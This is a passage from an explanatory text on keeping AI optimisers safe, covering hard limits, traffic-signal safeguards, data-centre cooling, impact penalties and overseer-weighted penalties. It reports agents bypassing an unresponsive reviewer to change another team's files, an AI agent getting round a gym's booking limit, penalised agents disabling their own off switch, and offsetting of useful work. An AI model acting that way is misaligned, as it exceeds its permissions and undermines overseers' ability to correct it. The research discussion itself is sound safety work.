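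Engineers can enforce a limit on actions directly by checking each command before it takes effect, but enforcing a limit on outcomes requires a forecast. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction for an AI system that cools large buildings. The system can always keep a setting within its permitted range, but it needs a model to predict whether the resulting sensor readings will stay within theirs.

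### How the limits treat the three plans

In the invented city, a planner with access only to signal timings can't order a power cut or impose the cordon charge. Suppose the city instead allows all three kinds of action but forbids any plan that removes more than 10% of trips. The table adds a fourth plan, a power cut in a few districts, which removes exactly 10% of trips. All the numbers are illustrative.

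| Plan | Total delay (vehicle-hours) | Access to signals only | At most 10% of trips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal retiming | 1,403 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cordon charge (7% of trips) | 1,057 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Power cut in a few districts (10%) | 897 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Citywide power cut (50%) | 47 | Blocked | Blocked |

Under the trip limit, the planner chooses the smaller power cut because it scores better than the cordon charge and stays within the limit. The city could also forbid cutting power to any home, but only if somebody thought of that rule. Restricting the planner to signals blocks both power cuts even if nobody has considered them, but it also blocks the cordon charge, which residents might have wanted.

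A planner that controls only signals still scores better when fewer people drive. It could hold cars at long red lights on the roads into the centre until some drivers gave up. If its detectors covered only the centre, the queues outside would not lower its score. The city therefore also needs to limit how far the planner can change each setting, as Beijing's Haidian district does.

### Safeguards in a US signal cabinet

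American traffic signals already have hard limits of this kind. A cabinet at the junction holds a controller, which switches the lights, and a separate monitor, which checks them. Software in a control centre can request a longer green or a different cycle, but the controller times the yellow light and the pedestrian signals from its own stored settings.

Engineers do not let an optimiser change the length of yellow lights or pedestrian crossing times, because it could get more cars through by shortening them. The 11th edition of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, which the US Federal Highway Administration published in December 2023, recommends a yellow light of about 3 to 6 seconds and forbids varying its length from one cycle to the next within a signal plan. For pedestrians, it generally recommends a walk signal of at least 7 seconds, followed by enough time for someone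 who has just left the kerb to cross at 3.5 feet per second, which is about 17 seconds on a road 60 feet wide.

The monitor guards against faults in the controller. Many cabinets follow NEMA TS 2, a National Electrical Manufacturers Association standard with a 2021 edition. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it detects what the lights are doing, whatever the software requested. Wire links on a removable card usually define which streams of traffic may have green together, and a planner connected through the network can't change them. If conflicting greens appear for about half a second, the monitor forces the lights to flash until a technician resets them.

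These safeguards address little besides collisions. A plan that gave a side street 8 seconds of green every three minutes could pass them all. The crossing time depends on an assumed walking speed. Someone who walks at 0.7 metres per second needs about 26 seconds to cross the 60-foot road, nine more than the standard calculation allows. The manual advises engineers to consider a lower speed where slower people routinely cross, but engineers can only do this if they know where those people cross.

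### Limits on expected costs

A planner that makes many decisions over time needs a more general way to state limits on outcomes. Researchers usually write the problem like this:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ,ₜ] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

The reward at time t is rₜ, such as the delay a traffic planner saves. Each cᵢ,ₜ measures a harm, such as trips lost or minutes ambulances spend waiting, and dᵢ is the limit on its total. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and harms. E is the average over everything that might happen. The planner looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total of each harm within its limit.

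One common solution uses Lagrange multipliers, which turn each limit into a price. With a single limit, the planner maximises:

score = reward − λ × (cost − limit)

Here λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. The method alternates between two steps. First, the planner finds the best plan under the current λ. Then the program raises λ if the plan's cost exceeded the limit, or lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost was below it.

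In the invented city, a 10% limit means the planner may remove at most 600 of the 6,000 trips an hour. The penalty for each lost trip starts at zero, so the planner removes all 6,000, which is 5,400 too many. If the program raises the penalty by 0.01 minutes of delay for each excess trip removed, the penalty becomes 54 minutes. The planner then removes only about 490 trips, 110 fewer than the limit allows, so the program lowers the penalty to 52.9 minutes. After more rounds, the penalty settles at about 50 minutes, with 5,400 trips left.

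With this method, the engineer no longer has to choose the value of a trip, as the repaired objective required. The engineer chooses how many trips the city may lose, and the method works out the value of a trip from that limit. A council can debate the number of lost trips much more easily than the number of minutes a trip is worth. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and it doesn't distinguish between trips lost to a charge and trips lost to a blackout.

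The planner also broke the limit badly in the first round, when it removed every trip. This does no harm in a simulator, but a planner that learned its prices this way on real streets would break the limit there while it was learning.

A limit on an average can also permit a rare disaster. Suppose a city requires that signals delay ambulances by no more than 10 seconds on average. If 99 ambulances lose no time and the hundredth waits 15 minutes, which could kill its patient, the average delay is 9 seconds and the plan complies.

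The city could instead limit the average delay of the most delayed 1% of ambulances, which is 15 minutes in this example. But that figure is hard to estimate, because a simulation with 200 ambulances would base it on only two of them. A limit on actions avoids the estimate. If the city requires every signal to turn green for an approaching ambulance, the planner doesn't need to predict how often ambulances will get stuck at red lights.

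### Data-centre cooling

In 2018, Google gave an optimiser control of the cooling in its data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had built a system that recommended more efficient cooling settings, and staff decided whether to apply each recommendation. This saved around 40% of the cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

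Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that staff found the system's recommendations useful but too much work to carry out. The staff asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without their help. It then began to control the cooling directly, under their supervision.

Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how combinations of actions would affect energy use. It rejects actions in which it has low confidence and looks for the combination that would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a second set of limits before carrying them out. If the AI still breaks a limit, the cooling switches to a neutral state. The operators can also take over from the AI at any time, with a smooth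 return to the ordinary automatic rules.

Google limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. These figures may not be directly comparable with the 40% for the advisory system, since the two reports don't establish a common baseline. One operator was amazed that the system had learned to save energy by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal. An optimiser can therefore surprise experts even within a narrow range, in this case with a useful plan.

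The case is encouraging, but cooling is an easier problem than traffic. Energy use is close to what the company wants to reduce, and thermometers can detect the main danger, overheating. No comparable instrument measures whether a city's residents can still get to work. The safety record also comes from the company that built the system.

Google and DeepMind later tried a similar method with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the program generates 100,000 combinations of settings that obey the limits on actions. Neural networks predict each combination's energy use and 24 other quantities that have limits of their own. The program discards any combination that seems likely to break a limit, with a margin for uncertainty, and usually picks the remaining one with the best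 energy forecast.

For each limited quantity, the networks predict the highest or lowest value in the period ahead instead of the average, because an average could mask a brief but dangerous peak. The researchers had found it very hard to assign specific penalties to violations. They also thought they could not guarantee that future readings would stay within a limit. The system therefore stays within those limits only if its predictions are right, and the team made manual adjustments where necessary.

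In live trials, the AI and Trane's existing controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI met the comfort limits about as often as the existing controller, but treats the trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's own data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, whereas *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as reinforcement learning. The safety checks would work with any optimiser, so this disagreement matters little for them.

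Newer systems control the cooling of data centres that run AI. In March 2026 Phaidra (2026), which sells such systems, announced that its learning agents had reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers in tests at working data centres. It said the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the agents to more of its sites. These are the vendor's own claims. According to WAM's *Ministry of Energy & Infrastructure, Khazna, Agility announce pilot* (2026), the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry announced a pilot of the same technology in February, before there were any results.

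### Language models above conventional controllers

Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 groups of studies in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*. They conclude that language models in traffic need a similar division of labour, with hard limits, low-level control and final authority left to accountable people or to specialist systems that others can verify independently. Fourteen of the systems they reviewed could use the results of one decision to change a later one. Thirteen of those had run only in simulated or virtual settings, one had reached a controlled real-world test, and none was in sustained routine use.

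*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) puts a filter between the language model and the traffic lights. A conventional forecasting program first proposes an action, such as extending the north-south green. The language model can accept the proposal or suggest a change, and gives its reasons. The filter then checks the result against a minimum green of 10 seconds, a maximum of 45, a 3-second yellow, and rules for pedestrians and emergency vehicles. If the suggestion breaks a rule, the filter changes it to the nearest permitted action or goes back to the forecasting program's proposal.

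The design is sensible, but Shi has not yet shown that it works. In the abstract, Shi reports better traffic flow and no violations after filtering, but the results section describes the figures as illustrative, to be replaced with real simulation output. Even a real count of zero violations would mean little, because a filter that blocks every green light under 10 seconds guarantees that none occur, and the count excludes harms that the rules don't cover.

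*Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the language model a narrower role. The model reads a short report of an incident, such as roadworks on the western approach, and changes the numbers for how many vehicles each lane can discharge. A conventional controller then uses those numbers to choose the signals. The researchers also gave the model six reports of past incidents and had it check its own reasoning.

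They tested this at one simulated junction. After a crash that blocked a whole approach in heavy traffic, average delay was 232 seconds with the system and 306 seconds when the same controller worked alone. With a more sophisticated controller, the system cut delay from 216 seconds to 185. During roadworks, it cut delay only from 140 seconds to 135 with the first controller. They also simulated elderly people crossing at 0.7 metres per second. With one of the models they tested, the share who got across during the green rose from 84% the first time the system faced the problem to 99% the second time.

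A model that can set only a few numbers can still set them unsafely. The first controller gives green to whichever phase has the largest weighted queue. If the model wrongly set the weights for a whole phase to zero, the controller would not choose that phase while cars were waiting elsewhere. A minimum green time applies only once a green has started, so the city would also need a maximum wait.

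*SimTIO* (Li and Ke, 2026) reports measured results for a more heavily filtered design. The language model can only pick from a list of changes that a program has already checked, such as a slightly different speed limit. A traffic simulator then tests each plan, and the final choice follows a fixed rule. The aim is to reduce delay on the ten worst stretches of road, which the program identifies before it changes anything, so that a plan can't score well by moving the jam elsewhere.

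A plan must not raise delay by more than 1% across the network, or by more than 5% on neighbouring roads. It must also preserve every trip's origin and destination, and must not reduce the share of trips that reach their destination. If no plan passes, the roads stay as they were. The requirements on trips would rule out the power cut, but also the cordon charge, since both remove trips.

Li and Ke ran the system on the street networks of five US cities, with three sets of invented trips for each. On average, it cut delay on the ten worst stretches by 9.2% and across the network by 2.8%. It found an acceptable improvement in 13 of the 15 cases, against 11 for random search and 12 for a simple rule of thumb. However, the rule of thumb cut delay slightly more on average, by 9.6%, and the language model had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative. Most of the benefit probably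 came from testing several plans and rejecting the bad ones. The limits affected the outcome, because rerouting and changes to the road layout never won, as their local gains didn't make up for the extra delay, the spillover onto other roads or the lost trips.

### Harms that nobody listed

The designers of all these systems had to decide in advance what to forbid. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) accept that constraints can stop a system with a flawed objective from misbehaving, but they object that this only shifts the difficulty from writing a perfect objective to writing a good set of constraints and weights. Boston's school optimiser, for example, could have followed a rule against changing any school's start time by more than an hour, but nobody had given it one.

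The complaint is right about limits on outcomes, because each harm needs its own entry on the list. It applies much less to limits on actions, because designers can list what the system may do and forbid everything else, which is far easier than listing every possible harm. If a planner can control only the traffic lights, its designers don't have to list harms such as spoiled food, stopped lifts or failed home ventilators.

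This protection works only if the system really lacks access, as TrafficClaw had no connection to the grid. The gym in Australia had a limit on advance bookings, but its software didn't enforce the limit properly and an AI agent got round it. An instruction not to touch the power supply is similarly weak if the agent has a working password for it.

Narrow authority can also rule out useful solutions, which creates pressure to widen it. At Wujiaochang, a signals-only planner could not have recommended the wider cycle lane that helped to solve the problem. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that Google would expand its system's operating range as the technology matured, to save more energy. Every such expansion brings back the problem of unforeseen harms, which is one reason researchers have looked for penalties that don't require a list of possible harms. A city that also lets its signal planner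 close streets must consider fire engines, bus stops, deliveries and people who can't walk far, and the limits it wrote for traffic lights may not cover any of them.

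## Penalties for side effects

An *impact penalty* is an amount that engineers subtract from a planner's objective in proportion to how much an action changes the world. Engineers don't have to list the possible harms, as they would to set hard limits on outcomes. An action that causes a blackout gets a large penalty because it changes so much, even if nobody thought of spoiled food or stopped lifts when they wrote the objective.

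Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this for AI systems far more powerful than a traffic planner. They argue that a list of forbidden harms has to keep growing as a system becomes more capable, because the system can affect more of the world. An AI told to filter the spam from one email account could succeed by shutting down the internet. Their objective is:

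U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary goal, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how much that change counts. Under this proposal, u should also have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that an enormous gain can't outweigh an enormous impact. A traffic planner's goal meets the first part of this condition, since the planner can't remove more than 100% of the delay.

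Defining R is the hard part, because everything an AI does changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The choice between apricots and biscuits could decide who wins, but they would not call it high-impact, because many small events could have swung the result.

One of their proposals is to pick millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest shift that the AI's presence causes in the probability of any combination of values for these quantities. An AI taking over the world would find it hard to leave them all undisturbed. A two-hour blackout in one city might disturb very few of them, so a city needs a measure that tracks local effects.

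### Lost options and changed abilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave measures that a program can calculate in a small simulated world. At each step, their agent receives:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The engineers compare the world with a baseline state, d is the distance between the two, and β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent that walks round a vase but still breaks eggs when its job is to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds the agent would save by walking into it, but the penalty for breaking the eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

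A simple choice for d is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This fails because it ignores the size of the damage. An agent can't undo one broken vase or a hundred, so both cost the same. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which counts the options an action destroys:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| states x. R(s; x) describes how easily the agent can reach x from s. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, it is lower for states that take longer to reach. Because of the "max", a state that becomes easier to reach adds nothing to the penalty.

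Suppose a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four possible states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase makes two states permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5 in the undiscounted version. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75.

The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical for anything more complex than a small grid. A hundred junctions with ten signal plans each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The undiscounted version would also penalise power cuts too lightly. It would penalise a death, but hardly penalise a two-hour power cut across a city, because the power comes back on.

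*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses goals in place of states. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, introduced it. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the system's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Overman and Bayati (May 2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the method as:

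score = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and a₀ is the baseline action. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best the system could do on goal i from then on if it took action a now. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses, and λ is the weight.

The other goals are useful because the engineers aren't sure their main objective is right. An action that greatly changes the system's ability to pursue many different goals will probably also affect what people really want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that Turner and his co-authors' agents were cautious but still effective even when these goals were randomly generated. They called this surprising, since random goals contain no information about what the designers wanted.

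### The penalty applied to the three plans

In the invented city, the reward is the share of delay a plan removes. The engineers pick four other goals: getting people to hospital, getting them to work, delivering goods and keeping homes powered. Each scores 1 if nothing changes, so the lower sum in the formula is 4. The table shows how each plan changes the four scores. All the numbers are illustrative.

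| Plan | Reward | Hospital | Work | Goods | Power | Summed change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal retiming | 0.08 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Cordon charge | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Power cut | 0.97 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −1.00 | 3.30 | 0.825 |

With a weight of 1, the power cut scores 0.97 − 0.825 = 0.145, the charge about 0.24 and retiming about 0.07, so the planner chooses the charge. The power cut and the charge score the same when 0.97 − 0.825λ = 0.30 − 0.0625λ, at a weight λ of about 0.88. The planner chooses the power cut below that weight, the charge from there to 4.4, and retiming from 4.4 to 6.4. At higher weights it does nothing.

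The penalty therefore works across a fivefold range of weights. The earlier repair, which gave each trip a value, was much more sensitive to the number the engineer picked. The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's advantage, because the changes in the table are also invented.

A planner with a weight of 2 would reject the power cut even without a goal about electricity, because a power cut also stops people from getting to hospital and to work. Without that goal, the power cut's penalty is 2.3 divided by 3, or about 0.77, and the charge's is about 0.08, so the planner chooses the power cut at weights below 0.98 instead of 0.88. The main advantage of the penalty over a list of forbidden outcomes is that it can penalise harms that nobody listed in the objective.

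However, the planner has to predict those effects. If its model of the city treats roads and electricity as unrelated, the planner will predict no harm to hospital trips and incur no penalty for it. The calculation also has to cover the whole evening. If it covered only the first minute, the penalty would be tiny, because a planner that could restore the power a minute later would lose almost none of its ability to keep homes powered.

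Smaller blackouts are harder to prevent. The power cut in a few districts, which stayed within the 10% limit on lost trips, removes about 41% of the delay. If it caused a fifth of the changes that the citywide cut causes, its penalty would be 0.165, and it would be the best plan at weights between about 0.85 and 1.07. At a weight of 1, the planner would therefore choose the local blackout instead of the citywide one. Averages across a city also hide harm concentrated on a few people. For example, the death of one patient on a home ventilator barely changes the hospital score.

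Armstrong and Levinstein consider setting the weight μ by trial, starting so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the AI could do nothing for a million steps and then jump straight to dangerous behaviour. The danger of a jump depends on whether the planner has moderate plans to choose from. In the invented city, engineers would get plenty of warning, because the planner would retime signals when the weight fell to 6.4 and introduce the charge at 4.4. If those two plans weren't available, it would do nothing until the weight fell to about 1.18 and then cut the power.

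### What to compare the city with

The *baseline* is the course of events against which engineers measure an action's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines and found that a poorly chosen one can make a penalised agent behave worse than an agent with no penalty.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. An agent penalised for every departure from that state has a reason to block changes made by people. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal by two equally long routes, one of which knocks the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent avoids a penalty by knocking it off first. A traffic planner with this baseline might give cyclists longer red lights when residents started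 to switch from cars to bicycles, because the switch would move the city away from its starting state.

A second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to block other people's changes, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own useful work. In another test, a vase moves towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, then puts the vase back and lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. A planner rewarded for clearing the main road could do the same. If drivers saved ten minutes on that road, the planner could hold them at a red light beyond the last detector until they were as late as before.

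The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for a change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. The program must also simulate some way into the future, because an agent that puts a vase on the belt has done no visible damage yet.

The table shows how agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty scored in these two tests and a third, in which the agent can push a box into a corner and never get it out. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it showed the unwanted behaviour.

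| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | Good | 0 | Good |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The stepwise baseline did well in all three. But these results are close to a best case, because the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true goal, which the agent never saw. A city couldn't choose β this way because it has no such score, and if it had one, it could give that to the planner as the objective.

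"Doing nothing" is also a bad baseline for traffic. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A signal controller that did nothing would leave one street on green and the other on red indefinitely. If a side street were the one on red, a plan that gave it 8 seconds of green every three minutes would count as an improvement.

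The existing timing plan must therefore be the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a similar default for the car, which is to follow the road, but note that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. Defining one for traffic signals is easy because the controllers already store the plan. With this baseline, the method resembles a penalty for departing from usual operation, although AUP penalises changes in abilities rather than changes in signals.

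But an old plan has faults too. If it gives slow walkers too little time to cross, AUP penalises the planner for giving them more. The plan also goes out of date. If a large housing estate opens after engineers last set the signals, AUP penalises the planner for every sensible adjustment to the new traffic.

Updating the baseline automatically would be worse. If each evening's baseline were the planner's actions from the evening before, a daily power cut would incur a penalty of 0.825 on the first evening and none after that, while the roads would stay clear every day. Engineers should update the baseline themselves, and only to plans they have reviewed.

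In a city with many separate planners, each system can have a low impact while all of them together have a large one, a problem that Armstrong and Levinstein raise for AI in general. If 200 junction controllers each add three seconds to the wait for pedestrians, none of them changes much, but somebody who crosses ten junctions on the way to the shops loses half a minute each way. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the others, but they describe this as a patch and not as proof that no other problems remain.

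### SafeLife

The early tests used tiny worlds with one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley released a harder set with *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). These tests build on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for tasks such as building patterns of cells in marked areas. One careless step can set off changes that keep spreading long after the agent has left.

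SafeLife measures side effects by keeping the world running after the agent's turn ends and averaging its state over many steps, according to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020). A snapshot would miss damage that was still spreading. Traffic poses the same problem, because a jam that starts at one junction can be at its worst half an hour later and several streets away.

Wainwright and Eckersley described their first agents as "performant but not safe". The agents did their tasks well but tended to wreck much of their surroundings. The researchers could subtract SafeLife's own measure of impact from the reward during training. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* instead used the measure to train a separate safety agent that could carry over to new tasks.

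*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on SafeLife. Random goals were no longer practical because the agent would have needed too much experience to learn how well it could pursue each one in such a complicated world. Instead, a neural network learned from random exploration to compress a picture of the grid into a single number, and the agent preserved its ability to raise that number. The number was not designed to reflect anything people value. In the published example, an ordinary agent and an AUP agent start from the same position, and the AUP agent leaves the surrounding green cells intact.

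These experiments showed that a general penalty could prevent damage nobody had specified, in a game world more complex than a small grid. They didn't establish how to use such a penalty outside a game. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but identified important open problems. *Low impact agency* (2023) concluded that even defining low impact still posed many theoretical and practical difficulties.

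### A weight that changes with experience

Overman and Bayati avoid two of the practical difficulties. They replace the calculated abilities with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models, and they let the weight λ change while the system runs. At each step, the main AI scores every available action for usefulness. The overseers score the same actions, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness score minus λ times the penalty.

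After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and adjusts the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss that the operators will accept, and η sets how fast the weight changes. With η and α both at 0.1, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. This resembles the Lagrange multiplier method for hard limits, but the adjustment continues while the system is in use.

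Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step t is at most:

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the system always chooses the baseline action. The second term shrinks towards zero, so the long-run average can't exceed α, whatever situations the system meets. The proof assumes that the baseline action causes no loss and that the system sees each loss correctly.

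They tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, each watching for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. Each figure in the table comes from ten runs of 100 steps.

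| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets. The rate slightly exceeded the 5% target in the first game, and Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the second term of the bound to vanish. The penalty reduced the reward only slightly in that game, and at the 15% target the reward matched the unpenalised player's. In *Pendragon Rising*, the 10% target cut violations by almost three-quarters but reduced the reward by about a quarter.

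It is encouraging that weaker models could restrain a stronger one. But another copy of Sonnet 4.5 reported each violation to the system immediately and also determined the baseline action. City officials would often learn of a harm weeks later, if at all.

The same rule would work badly in the invented city. Suppose the planner chooses one plan a day with the penalties from the earlier table, and a power cut counts as a loss of 1 and the charge as no loss. With a starting weight of zero and η and α at 0.1, the planner cuts the power every day for the first ten days, until the weight passes 0.88. It then uses the charge for three days, until the weight falls to 0.87, and cuts the power again. From then on it cuts the power every tenth day, which is the 10% rate that the operators said they would accept.

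A high starting weight only postpones this. If the weight starts at 5, the planner retimes signals and later introduces the charge, and nothing goes wrong for over a year. But each harmless day lowers the weight by 0.01, and on day 414 it is low enough that the planner cuts the power.

If the operators set α to zero, the weight never falls. The planner would still cause nine blackouts with a starting weight of zero, but none with a starting weight of 5. Starting at 5 is the safe choice for a harm as serious as a blackout, although the weight then stays at 5 and the planner never reaches the useful charge. Slow feedback makes the early period worse. With α at 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, the planner would cause 40 blackouts before it changed its behaviour if news of each one took 30 days to arrive.

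A limit on the long-run rate of losses always permits some losses, but some harms are too severe to allow even once. Even a target of 0.1% would allow a planner that decides once a day to cause a disaster about every three years. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say that it should work alongside checks on individual actions. For a traffic planner, the method makes most sense for frequent, minor harms, such as long waits on side streets, while a hard limit should rule out the power cut.

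### A penalty on harmful favours

Language models can also respond to a penalty that engineers simply describe to them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that work on separate tasks in the same codebase. One agent needs a change to a file that the other controls. The rules say a reviewer must make such changes, but the reviewer isn't responding. The second agent often makes the change anyway to help the first, although it gains nothing by doing so.

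Some favours break software that belongs to a third team, which has no agent present. For instance, one agent needed longer product codes, and the other lengthened the codes for every program that used the same function. In every task in the test, the obvious change caused this kind of damage, but a more careful change would have met the request without harming anyone.

Without a penalty, the agents did a favour in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favours harmed the absent team. The researchers then told the agents they would lose 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed. The share of harmful favours fell to 24.1%, and favours fell to 70.5% of tasks. The success rate of the agents that needed help also fell by seven percentage points.

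There were 200 tasks in each condition, so these rates correspond to 155 favours without the penalty, of which 68 were harmful, and 141 with it, of which 34 were harmful. Harmless favours therefore rose from 87 to 107. Most of the improvement came from agents that still helped but in a safer way, such as making the longer code an option and leaving the old length as the default. However, in one case an agent that had safely helped without the penalty endorsed the same harmless change under the penalty but left it for the absent reviewer.

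The result is weaker evidence for general impact penalties than it may seem, because the researchers named the harm and could count it exactly, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's idea is meant for harms that nobody has named. The result is closer to that of the farm game, in which models spared the animals once the briefing listed them as part of the score. The agents also saw a running record of their penalties, and seeing this information may explain part of the result. All these runs used a single model, GPT-6 Luna.

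Another condition suggests that information about the harm matters a good deal. The researchers dropped the penalty and told the agents after each task exactly which change had broken the other team's software. Favours rose to 87% of tasks, and 20.7% of those favours were harmful. There were 36 harmful favours, about as many as under the penalty, but 138 harmless ones. When a city can trace a harm to a particular change, it should probably tell the planner which change caused it, as well as adjust the score.

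### Large changes that people want

The most common complaint about impact penalties is that they discourage good changes along with bad ones. Suppose the invented city could run a better bus network that would remove 40% of the delay and make it far easier to reach hospitals and jobs and to deliver goods. If the gains in those three scores add up to 1.2, the penalty is 0.3, and the bus network scores lower than the cordon charge at any weight above 0.42. Every weight high enough to rule out the power cut therefore also rules out the better bus network, which harms none of the four goals.

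Counting only losses would fix this example. The bus network would incur no penalty, so it would score higher than the charge at any weight and higher than the power cut at any weight above 0.69. Relative reachability already counts only losses, and engineers can change AUP to do the same.

However, in one test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalised only for losses relative to inaction disabled their own off switch to make sure that they reached their goal. Agents penalised for any change from that baseline left the switch alone. An agent that can't be switched off can achieve more, and a measure of losses ignores that gain. A traffic planner that obtained a password for the power grid would likewise become more able to pursue all its goals. A city could count only losses in what residents can do, while also penalising any increase in the planner's own control, but nobody appears to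 have tested that combination on traffic.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting from the penalty the large effects that people have asked for. They think this is feasible because people usually know the good they want much more precisely than the harm they fear. In their most elaborate example, a laser needs two coordinates to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Two AIs each supply one coordinate, and each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate counts as having almost no impact. With both switched on, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can move around and see each other, and it is far too delicate to use in a city.

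A plain exemption is more practical. If the council has voted for a cordon charge, engineers can leave the intended drop in car trips out of the penalty and still penalise the planner for everything else the scheme changes. This again requires a list, though a short one.

The city can also apply the penalty only to actions the planner takes by itself. It could rank the planner's proposals without the penalty, so that the bus network appears near the top of the list and the council can consider it. The power cut would rank above the bus network, but a council that reads the list would reject it.

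## Staying close to tested operation

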